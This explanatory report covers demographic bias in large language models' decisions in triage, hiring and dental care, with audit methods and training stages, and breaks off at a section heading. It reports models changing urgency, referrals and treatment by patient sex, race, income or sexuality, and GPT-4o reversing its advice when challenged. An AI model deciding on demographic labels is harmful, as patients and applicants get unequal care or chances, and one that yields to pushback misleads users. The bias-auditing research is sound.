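# Demographic bias in the decisions of large language models, and what training contributes to it

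## What demographic bias in a model's decision means, and how models are trained

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People now use these models to make or advise on decisions about other people, such as how soon a patient needs care or which applicant gets an interview. Such a decision is demographically biased if the model's choice changes when only the person's stated gender, race, age or a similar trait changes.

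*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gives a clear example of demographic bias. Wong wrote a short first-person account of a patient with a two-week headache that painkillers do not relieve, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. One version ended "I'm a 25-year-old man and this has never happened to me before," and the other replaced "man" with "woman". The model had to return a diagnosis, a severity score and one of three actions: emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong ran each version thirty times on each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for the man in 96.7% of runs and for the woman in 6.7%. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Wong changed the patient's age to 65, the difference disappeared in all three models.

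The severity scores barely changed, so the models did not treat the woman's symptoms as mild. Wong attributes the difference to the diagnosis. Idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull with no visible cause, is five to nine times as common in women as in men, mostly in women of childbearing age, and doctors usually manage it outside hospital. Gemini named it for every 25-year-old woman and for 77% of the men. Claude's answers fit this explanation less well. They mentioned the condition for both sexes in every run, but for men they nearly always listed a possible brain mass as well. Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent examination either way, because the condition can cause permanent loss of sight.

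Wong did not have clinicians judge the case, so we can't tell from the figures which rate is closer to correct. Many of the "doctor's appointment" answers did recommend a prompt appointment. But the experiment does show that changing one word changed the recommendation. That word is a demographic label, which is a word, name or other cue in a prompt that indicates a person's gender, race, age or similar trait. The difference of ninety percentage points between Claude's two rates is a decision gap, the difference between two groups in how often, or how strongly, a model chooses a given outcome on otherwise identical cases. Larger studies use the same design. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes one with 1,000 emergency cases and 32 patient backgrounds.

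A decision gap can favour either group, and calling a difference a decision gap does not imply that it is fair or unfair. Gender is sometimes a legitimate reason to order a different test. By Wong's standard, gender should change the urgency only where it is clinically relevant to it. That standard is a norm that someone has to defend, because the percentages cannot justify it.

### Association, portrayal and decision

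The literature uses "bias" for several things that need separate names, because evidence for one often gets quoted as evidence for another.

A stereotypical association is a model's tendency to treat a trait or role as more probable with one group than with another. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures it with a word game adapted from psychology. The model receives a shuffled list of words, some to do with weddings and some with offices, and must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings plus the share of Ben's that concern offices, minus one. It is 1 if Julia gets all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, and 0 if each name gets an even mixture. The model makes no hiring decision in this game, so the score measures only association.

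A stereotyped portrayal is a pattern in what a model writes about people. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) reproduces two reference letters that a model wrote for 22-year-old students at the same university. Kelly's letter praises her interpersonal skills and teamwork, while Joseph's calls him a natural leader. Both letters are complimentary, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to object. A portrayal can still influence a decision indirectly, if an admissions officer reads the letters.

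Decision bias concerns what happens to a person, such as whether they get a bed, a loan or a place on a shortlist. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) distinguishes allocational from representational harm. An allocational harm occurs when someone receives less favourable treatment because an application acted on the model's answer. A representational harm lies in how the model depicts or rates a group, whether or not anything is being allocated.

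Havinga also distinguishes the probabilities inside a model from the answer that an application uses. Suppose a model gives "yes, approve the loan" a probability of 0.58 for a woman and 0.54 for an otherwise identical man. An application that acts on the more probable answer approves both, so the preference has no effect. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the preference is smaller, but the application approves the woman and rejects the man. Repetition can also magnify a slight preference for one option. If a model gives that option a probability of 0.55 in each of a hundred cases, an application that always takes the top answer will choose it every time.

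A stereotypical association can fail to produce a decision gap for several reasons. The preference may be too small to change the top answer, or the associated trait may be irrelevant to the question. A real case also usually contains better evidence than the demographic label. A model that would pair Julia's name with wedding words in a game may still rank her on her qualifications when the prompt includes her application.

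*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) takes three separate measurements, using Chilean surnames that suggest a person is or isn't wealthy. In the first, the model must divide 100 points among universities of differing prestige, given only a surname. The second asks the same question but allows the model to answer that a surname isn't enough to go on. In the third, the model scores applications that are identical except for the name. A model could strongly associate surnames with prestige when forced to answer, decline to infer anything when allowed to, and score the applications alike. The reverse is also possible, because an association that the forced question barely detects might still change a decision when the application contains little other information.

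Researchers disagree about how often biased word associations accompany biased decisions. Bai and colleagues regard an association score as an early sign of discriminatory behaviour that nobody has yet found, while Abdullah X holds that auditors must measure decisions to learn about them. Earlier research gives mixed answers, according to the review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025). It is safest to use word-association results only to support claims about word associations.

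### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and measure of success. Most commercial developers publish little about these stages. Two open projects document every stage: Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss public institutions.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that came next more probable. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with web pages as the largest source.

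This objective rewards a model for reproducing demographic regularities. Suppose that after some phrase about a nurse, the corpus continues with "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50, while a model that splits them evenly has one of 0.69, so training pushes the model towards 80/20. The penalty is the same whether the imbalance reflects who works as a nurse, who gets written about, or prejudice.

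Developers' choices also shape the corpus. Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages by topic, scored them for quality with an automatic classifier, discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. If the classifier gives higher scores to kinds of writing in which some groups seldom appear, or appear in a few set roles, the filter changes what the model learns about those groups. The filtering procedure alone does not show that this happens, so it would need to be tested.

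Mid-training comes next, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than what comes after, which mixes specialised material such as mathematics and code with more general text. The objective is usually still next-token prediction. In Olmo 3 this phase uses about 100 billion tokens, and more than half of them come from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. GPT-4o mini produced one of these sources by rewriting Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions, and a Qwen model produced another by writing questions about Wikipedia passages. A model can therefore pick up demographic patterns in this phase from text generated by another developer's fully trained model.

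The result is a base model, which is fluent and broadly informed but tends to continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. All the later training that turns it into an assistant is called post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after pretraining. Developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want, and the model again learns to predict text, this time the text of those answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as drawing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones. Other models can write the answers, as they did for many of the 3.7 million text examples listed in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). About 7% of those examples are medical, including a large set of exam-style questions. When the right answer to an exam question depends on the patient being a young woman, the model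 learns a rule that is sound for that question, but it may apply the rule too broadly to other patients.

This stage also includes safety examples, which show the model which requests to refuse. Xu and colleagues found that one public safety dataset contained refusals of harmless prompts and some answers to dangerous ones, so they had one model rewrite the responses and another check them. Examples of this kind could teach a model to decline a question about which sex makes better leaders, but they do not appear to teach it anything about ranking two candidates for a leadership post.

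Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give scores that predict those judgments, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point.

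Raters' assumptions about men and women, or about what a tactful answer sounds like, can affect their verdicts. In Apertus 1.5, the rater is a language model. For the fixed set of comparisons, Xu and colleagues gathered answers from 24 models and had a Qwen model score each for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each prompt, they labelled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. None of the four criteria concerns equal treatment, and such a criterion would be hard to add because the judge scores answers to one prompt at a time, while a decision gap exists only between two prompts, the man's and the woman's. Advice to see a doctor this week, for example, can look reasonable unless it is compared with the answer given to the other patient.

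Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a check that a program can run. The model attempts a problem, often several times, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass. Xu and colleagues compare mathematical answers with known solutions, run code against test cases and check mechanically whether an answer follows a formatting rule. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, explains that when every prompt has an unambiguous check, the developers don't need a reward model, whose errors could otherwise steer the training.

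This stage seems to leave the least room for demographic patterns, since few of the problems concern people and the check doesn't measure how the answer treats them. For the same reason, the check does nothing to close an existing gap. When the problems do concern people, as some legal or medical exam questions do, the answer key reflects any assumptions its writers made. The training also changes parameters that the model uses for everything else, so it could affect decisions about people.

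The order of the last two stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 puts RLVR before DPO, and its smaller version gets a further short stage in which a judge model comments on answers based on a published charter of values. Attributing a bias to "the last stage of training" therefore requires checking which stage came last for that model.

### Two explanations

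One explanation of decision gaps is that models learn them from human text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain stereotypes in a similar way in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They describe stereotypes as frequent word pairings like any others, which a model learns through the same process by which it learns the language. If this also explains decision gaps, a gap should already be present in the base model, follow the patterns of the pretraining corpus, and persist through different kinds of post-training.

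The other explanation emphasises post-training, which might hide a bias, alter it or add one. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may hide bias, by analogy with people who learn egalitarian norms and stop voicing their prejudices without losing them. A model could likewise learn to reject a stereotype when asked about it but still use it in a decision that never mentions it. If post-training alters a bias, the gap should grow, shrink or change direction from the base model to the assistant. The best-known account of how post-training might add a bias is overcorrection, the hypothesis that training meant to remove bias against a group produces favouritism towards it. If so, the assistant should show a gap that its base model lacks.

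More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. Its triage gap could come from medical text, for example, and its hiring gap from preference training. The obvious test is to give the same cases to a base model and to the assistant made from it. Mid-training makes the result harder to interpret, because a base model trained on billions of tokens written by other assistants may already show effects of their post-training.

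## How an audit isolates the effect of a demographic label

Testing either explanation requires a reliable way to measure the decision gap. Records of real decisions don't provide one, because if a hospital's model sends more men than women to the emergency room, the men may have been sicker. A counterfactual audit rules out such differences by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the demographic label.

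Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They picked first names that were much more common among either Black or White babies in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the birth records but which many people did not associate with Black men.

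Most job advertisements were sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, one résumé was randomly given a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

### Running the audit on a model

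An auditor can give a language model two versions of a case that differ only in a demographic label and compare the answers directly, because the model can start each call with no record of earlier ones. An employer, by contrast, would probably notice receiving the same résumé under two names.

The auditor first prepares a case, either by writing a vignette or by editing a real document. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They removed details that could contradict a newly assigned identity, such as a mention of a husband, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large, diverse Texas universities. The case also has to leave the decision open, because the label is unlikely to change the answer if the model would say "yes" to nearly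 any version of the prompt.

Next, the auditor varies the label. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They then asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this check, an auditor could mistake a model's failure to detect race or gender for equal treatment.

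The auditor then runs each version several times, because models usually pick each token partly at random. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also gave both versions of a case the same seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. This keeps the randomness as similar as possible between versions. The models had to return their decisions in a fixed format so that a program could score them without interpreting prose.

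Finally, the auditor compares the versions of each case with one another. Some cases are far more serious than others, and comparing within a case stops that variation from obscuring a small effect of the label.

### Net gap and flip rate

Suppose an auditor gives a model 1,000 cases, describing the patient in each case once as a man and once as a woman, and asks whether the patient should go to the emergency room. The two answers match in 935 cases. In 40 cases the model recommends the emergency room only for the man, and in 25 only for the woman.

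The net decision gap is the difference between the two kinds of change, divided by the number of cases, which here is (40 − 25)/1,000, or 1.5 percentage points. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changed, which here is (40 + 25)/1,000, or 6.5%. If there were 300 changes in each direction, the flip rate would be 60%, but the net gap would be zero because the changes would cancel out.

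McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between 40 and 25 could be due to chance. If the label has no effect, each changed pair is equally likely to go in either direction. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, which here is 225/65, or about 3.5. This falls just short of the usual threshold of 3.84, which chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time. The result doesn't establish equal treatment, because the 95% confidence interval for the net gap runs from roughly zero to three points, and a gap of three points would matter in a busy hospital.

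In a similar comparison between employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that 111 favoured the White-sounding names and 46 favoured the Black-sounding ones. The rest treated both groups equally, and most of these called no one. The same formula gives about 27 for those counts, far above the threshold.

If running an identical prompt twice changes 5% of the model's answers, about 50 of the 65 flips would have happened without any change of label. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call this background rate the instability floor and derive exactly how it relates to the flip rate.

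Let *p* be the probability that the model sends the man to the emergency room and *q* the probability that it sends the woman. Two runs of the man's version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is that version's floor. One run of each version disagrees with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). This flip rate equals the average of the two versions' floors plus (*q* − *p*)², so a small effect of the label barely raises it. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the man's floor is 50%, the woman's is 48%, and the flip rate is 50%. An auditor who compared the flip rate with the man's floor would see no difference, even though the model is ten percentage points more likely to send the woman. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The net gap, *q* − *p*, is much better for detecting a consistent effect because it grows in proportion to the effect.

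The net gap can also miss effects of the label, because opposite effects in different cases can cancel. In the invented example, the flip rate exceeds the floor by 1.5 points. If the floor is 5% for both versions, the formula implies a typical shift of about 12 points per case (the square root of 0.015), much larger than the net gap. The label could be pushing some patients towards the emergency room and others away from it. But the excess is less than two standard errors from zero, so the auditor would need many more runs of each case to find out whether this is happening.

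The floor, or the rate at which identical runs disagree, varies widely by decision and model. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 unchanged vignettes ten times each on an endpoint identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, and 8.7% of pairs disagreed. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

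Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero makes a model choose its most probable token every time. This eliminated inconsistent answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, but a model on a commercial server still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. A temperature of zero can also change what the audit measures. As in Havinga's loan example, a tiny shift in probability across 50% then flips the answer every time, but the same shift would barely change the decision rate in a product that samples its answers.

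Changing a demographic label also changes the prompt's wording, and models can change their answers after any rewording. Rerunning an identical prompt doesn't measure this source of noise. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. They then reanalysed an earlier medical dataset with two Llama models, changing either the patient's gender or the style of writing. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the change had an effect larger than the models' run-to-run noise, but only two of those effects were also larger than that of a paraphrase of similar length.

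The paraphrase test may be too demanding. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can slightly change a case's clinical meaning, which would inflate the baseline. The test can also miss a consistent bias, because a demographic swap can push answers in one direction even if it flips no more of them than a paraphrase does. In a separate test, the researchers asked models whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which would take an evenly balanced answer from 50% to 38%. But the model gave most answers with such high confidence that the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of them than a paraphrase did. The same bias could matter more in a harder classification task.

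### The dental radiograph audit

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to 705 panoramic dental X-rays. Every image came with the same invented history of a 42-year-old with private insurance and three weeks of intermittent discomfort. Ten versions of the prompt combined five racial or ethnic labels with two sexes. One control version filled both fields with "Not stated", and another left the fields out. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each assessed every image under all 12 conditions at temperature zero, for a total of 25,380 calls.

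The models returned a diagnosis, a treatment plan and several ratings, including how invasive the treatment should be (from 1 for monitoring to 5 for extraction or surgery), the prognosis (from 1 for excellent to 5 for hopeless) and their confidence out of 100. Saravi and colleagues counted how often each answer differed from the answer to the "Not stated" version, and how often it differed between the two controls, neither of which contains demographic information. The table converts the control counts to shares of the 705 images so that the two measures can be compared.

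| Rating | Change | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasiveness | Race and sex filled in | 3.8% | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Invasiveness | Empty fields deleted | 5.2% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Prognosis | Race and sex filled in | 4.6% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Prognosis | Empty fields deleted | 6.0% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Confidence | Race and sex filled in | 5.0% | 45.6% | 9.7% |
| Confidence | Empty fields deleted | 6.5% | 52.3% | 9.2% |

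The 45.6% is not a sound measure of demographic bias, because deleting two empty fields changed about as many ratings as filling them in. For GPT-5.4, the controls differed significantly in invasiveness and confidence, so "Not stated" is not a neutral baseline. Saravi and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and commercial models' answers can vary even at temperature zero.

The comparisons between groups are sounder. Each one subtracts the same control from both versions of an image, such as the Black and the White version, so the control cancels out. Claude rated the prognosis of Black patients 0.055 of a step worse than that of White patients, and that of Asian patients 0.029 of a step better. GPT-5.4 recommended treatment 0.052 of a step more invasive for Hispanic patients than for White patients, and Gemini recommended treatment 0.026 of a step more invasive for Black patients. Claude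 gave women a slightly better prognosis than men, Gemini gave them a slightly worse one, and GPT-5.4 showed no sex effects. All these differences were statistically significant, and all were smaller than 0.06 of a step.

The scales allow only whole numbers, so the average shift of 0.055 is not the amount by which any one patient's prognosis moved. If every change was one step, then for every thousand patients, about 55 more moved a step worse than moved a step better when the label was Black instead of White. Saravi and colleagues used only one phrase for each group, so an odd response to the phrase "Black/African American" would look the same as a response to the group.

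The disagreement between the models was far larger. Under the "Not stated" control, Gemini diagnosed an impacted tooth in 85.1% of images and GPT-5.4 in 83.8%, while Claude did so in 2.6% and diagnosed deep decay in 82.0%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.009 to 0.159 across pairs of models. Gemini and GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa, but it was still low because two models that both diagnose an impacted tooth in most images will often agree by chance.

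Saravi and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for accuracy, but the dataset's expert annotations allow a rough check. Experts had marked an impacted tooth in 36% of the images and deep decay in 45.5%, so all three models must have given their most common diagnosis for many images in which the experts had not marked that condition. Claude also recommended root canal treatment, or something similar, for 97.3% of patients. A model that recommends the same treatment for nearly everyone will show a small decision gap on treatment, but a model that responds more to the image may show a larger one.

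### Names, order and wording

Saravi and colleagues stated race outright. Many audits use names instead, which signal several traits at once. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that employers might infer social class as well as race from a name like Lakisha. They found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who had given their children that name.

Language models sometimes associate Black-coded names with lower status. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a check in which four models rated the names used in an audit. One model classed 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, another classed none of them that way, and no model did so for a White-coded name. Some models also rated the Black-coded names as less familiar. If such a model then ranks a Black-named applicant lower, the cause could be race, status or rarity. To separate race from status,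 an auditor would have to vary race while holding perceived status fixed. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* recommends similar care in interpreting names, because they can mix ancestry or class with broader cultural cues.

First names also differ in popularity and in the age they suggest. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave small open models a sentence such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday" and two first names to choose from. Most of the models favoured names that were common in the 1980s over names from the 2010s, and all favoured more popular names. An auditor who chooses names only for race can accidentally introduce differences in age or popularity. Using several names per group helps, because one unusual name then has less influence. Young and Matthews used two per group, and Gaebler and colleagues used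 twenty.

An explicit label avoids these ambiguities but may prompt unusually careful answers, since post-training teaches models to be cautious about race and sex. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares explicit labels with indirect cues such as dialect. In 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender, relying on a single cue led to a different conclusion from the one most cues supported.

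Neither kind of cue covers every way an application can reveal race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from their applications and found that a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. An audit that changes only names would not detect the bias in a hiring model that ignored names but gave lower scores to applicants who had held jobs done mostly by women.

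When a model chooses between candidates, the order in which they are listed can affect its choice more than their demographic labels do. In the experiment by Bhetwal and colleagues, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second, depending on the model, which was a larger effect than that of gender, age, popularity or race. They randomised the order, which stops it from favouring one group on average. The audit is still less able to detect the effect of a label, because a model that picks the first name 95% of the time leaves few choices for anything else to influence.

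An audit can check whether the prompt's wording affects its results by repeating the test with reworded instructions. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 produce four versions of their instructions by translating them into another language and back, and the estimated gaps changed only modestly. The answer format can affect results more. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compares audits that rate applicants one at a time with audits that rank them, and concludes that this choice affects the results about as much as demographics do. Answer format also affects how models rank the value of different people's lives.

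An audit that makes many comparisons will probably find some significant differences by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their second study, of which about 69 would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no real differences existed, so they applied a stricter standard. They also tested for equivalence, which requires the whole confidence interval for a difference to lie within a margin too small to matter. This test separates evidence that there is no important difference from a result that is merely inconclusive. Their pain ratings were equivalent within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale, but their first study could not rule out gaps of around 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

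### When a difference is justified

An audit can't determine whether a label should have changed a decision, and in medicine, labels such as age and sex often should. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a 30-year-old woman, but not a man, has pain in the lower abdomen, and chest pain suggests different causes at 25 and at 75. In such cases, a decision gap of zero can mean that the model is making a mistake.

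In hiring, a first name carries no information about an applicant's ability to teach. Gaebler and colleagues assume that two otherwise identical people should receive similar decisions, as do most employment audits. Medical audits can assume this only where the label has no bearing on the decision. Yang and colleagues, for instance, hold that a patient's race should not affect the prescription of pain medicine when everything else is equal.

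As a safeguard, auditors can decide in advance which differences would be acceptable. Bellibatlu and colleagues listed pairs of traits and decisions and recorded which direction of difference is clinically defensible for each pair. They also propose that clinicians define a range of acceptable actions for each case. An auditor could then distinguish a label that shifts the choice between two reasonable treatments from one that leads to a wrong treatment. The proposal is still untested, since only one clinician has reviewed draft ranges, some of which were outside her specialty. The ranges also come from published medical rules, so if following those rules leaves everyone undertreated, a model that follows them will still pass.

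To get a physician baseline, researchers give doctors the same pairs of cases. If doctors also send the 65-year-old to hospital sooner than the 25-year-old, the model's age gap may reflect ordinary medical knowledge. If they treat the two alike, the gap needs another explanation. But doctors' decisions can be biased too, and a model that matched them would reproduce that bias. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

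An audit is more informative when the correct answers are known, because they show who is harmed. If every patient in the 1,000 invented cases needed the emergency room, the model wrongly kept 40 women and 25 men away, though it sent the same patients when their sex was switched. If no patient needed it, the same 65 flips sent 40 men and 25 women there unnecessarily. The net gap is 1.5 points either way. Saravi and colleagues had no correct answers for treatment or prognosis, so they describe their results as "demographic-cue sensitivity" and not as clinical bias.

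However, correct answers are easiest to find for clear-cut cases, and a label may have more influence on borderline ones. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their 16 vignettes ten times, the results varied between runs for 21 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision. An audit restricted to cases with an undisputed answer could leave out many of the decisions that a label is most able to change.

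## Medical decisions when the patient's label changes

Several later medical audits build on the Mount Sinai study of emergency cases, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*, half of its 1,000 cases came from real patients and half were synthetic. The researchers presented each case in 31 versions with a demographic label and one control without a label. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

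All nine models changed some of their recommendations when only the patient's label changed. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

### Emergency care and mental health

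*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a smaller, earlier version of the study, gives detailed effect sizes. The researchers used 500 synthetic vignettes, 23 labels and an unlabelled control. They asked nine models whether the case was urgent, which tests to run, and whether the patient needed admission or a mental health assessment. For each model, they calculated the absolute difference between each label's average answer and the control's, then averaged these differences across the labels.

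| Decision | Average distance from control (lowest to highest model) | Significant shifts with all models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 0.7% to 2.3% | More urgent for Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients |
| Tests | 0.3% to 1.2% | More advanced for high-income patients, less for low-income patients |
| Treatment | 1.0% to 2.4% | More admissions for Arab, Middle Eastern, Black, unhoused and transgender patients, fewer for middle-income patients and students |
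| Mental health | 2.2% to 25.0% | More assessments for gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender and unhoused patients |

The distances for the first three decisions are small, and some may be noise. Omar and colleagues ran each version only once, and random variation raises an average that ignores direction, because differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. Seven of the nine models showed no significant differences in triage. The pooled increase in urgency for the groups in the table was only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points.

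The mental health gap is much larger, and all nine models showed it. Omar and colleagues list five cases in which at least five models recommended a mental health assessment only after a label was added. One patient had lower back pain after lifting a heavy box, and another had severe chest pain spreading to the back. Two doctors who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for an assessment.

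In four of the five examples, the label "heterosexual" also triggered the recommendation. Part of the effect may therefore come from mentioning sexuality at all. A model could treat sexuality as relevant because a note about back pain mentions it.

Omar and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment for the labelled patient but not for the control. They classed 30 as explicit bias because the model justified the difference by the patient's background. GPT-4o withdrew its recommendation in 20 of those 30 cases and in 4 of the other 10, or 60% overall. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias 67% of the time in the published study, which matches the preprint's rate for the explicit cases alone. These reversals are weak evidence that the model can correct itself, since a model may also give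 way simply because someone has challenged it.

The published study's most quoted figure is that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but accounts differ on what the comparison is. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares these groups with other patients. TechTarget, which interviewed one of the senior authors, compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated.

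Suppose doctors think 5 of 100 patients need an assessment, and a model recommends one for 30 of the 100 when they are labelled gay and for 25 when they have no label. The model recommends assessments for the labelled patients six times as often as the doctors would, but only 1.2 times as often as it does for the unlabelled ones. The preprint reports an increase of about 32% for LGBTQIA+ patients relative to both heterosexual and unlabelled patients, and no sixfold gap between groups. TechTarget's reading is more plausible, so the sixfold figure should not be quoted as a gap between patient groups.

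Researchers from the same group then tested other specialties. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) again found more mental health recommendations for unhoused patients and some transgender patients. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The researchers gave 12 models 100 synthetic cases of dizziness, each with 33 descriptions of the patient and one neutral version, and ran every combination ten times.

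Compared with the neutral version, the models referred Black transgender women for mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often, and patients experiencing homelessness 7.7 points less often. They recommended brain imaging 4 points more often for low-income patients. In the emergency study, by contrast, low-income patients had received fewer tests.

The complaint itself may explain the reversal, though nobody has tested this. The referral rate fell by 12 points, so the models must have referred at least 12% of the neutral patients. Anxiety can cause dizziness, and a label such as homelessness may have shifted the models toward other causes. In the emergency cases, few patients had an obvious reason for a referral, so a label was more likely to add a reason than remove one.

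### Sex and race in triage

The emergency study changed one label at a time, so it could have missed effects specific to Black women, for example. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applied all 12 combinations of two sexes and six racial groups to real emergency records from 190 patients, which gave 2,280 cases. Seven models rated each case from 1 (needs immediate life-saving care) to 5 (not urgent).

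Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex, race or the two combined. The other five models showed an effect of race, though Llama 3.1 70B's averages for the 12 groups differed by at most 0.06 of a level. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet also rated women as more urgent than men, by 0.1 to 0.3 of a level. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, with an average of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for White men.

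Lee and colleagues write that White men were the least preferred group in every model. Their averages show this for only three of the seven models, and in one of those three White men tied for least preferred. GPT-4o gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients, and Gemini gave it to Black men, although its differences were not significant.

Some of the larger gaps also seem to be based on few patients. The 12 averages for GPT-4o mini are all whole numbers divided by 65, which suggests that they cover 65 patients rather than 190. Similarly, the averages for Claude 3 Haiku are consistent with 60 patients, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet with 42. If the other patients were left out because a model gave unusable answers, the remaining patients may not be typical.

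Lee and colleagues also asked four of the models to reason step by step before answering, but this did not reliably remove the bias. It cut GPT-4o mini's gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level, and the effect of race was no longer significant in either Claude model. Race still affected the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and in GPT-4o the combined effect of sex and race became significant.

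Where priority differed between groups, it was mostly higher for those that often receive worse care. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused this, but they tested no base models.

### Ambiguous cases: eating disorders

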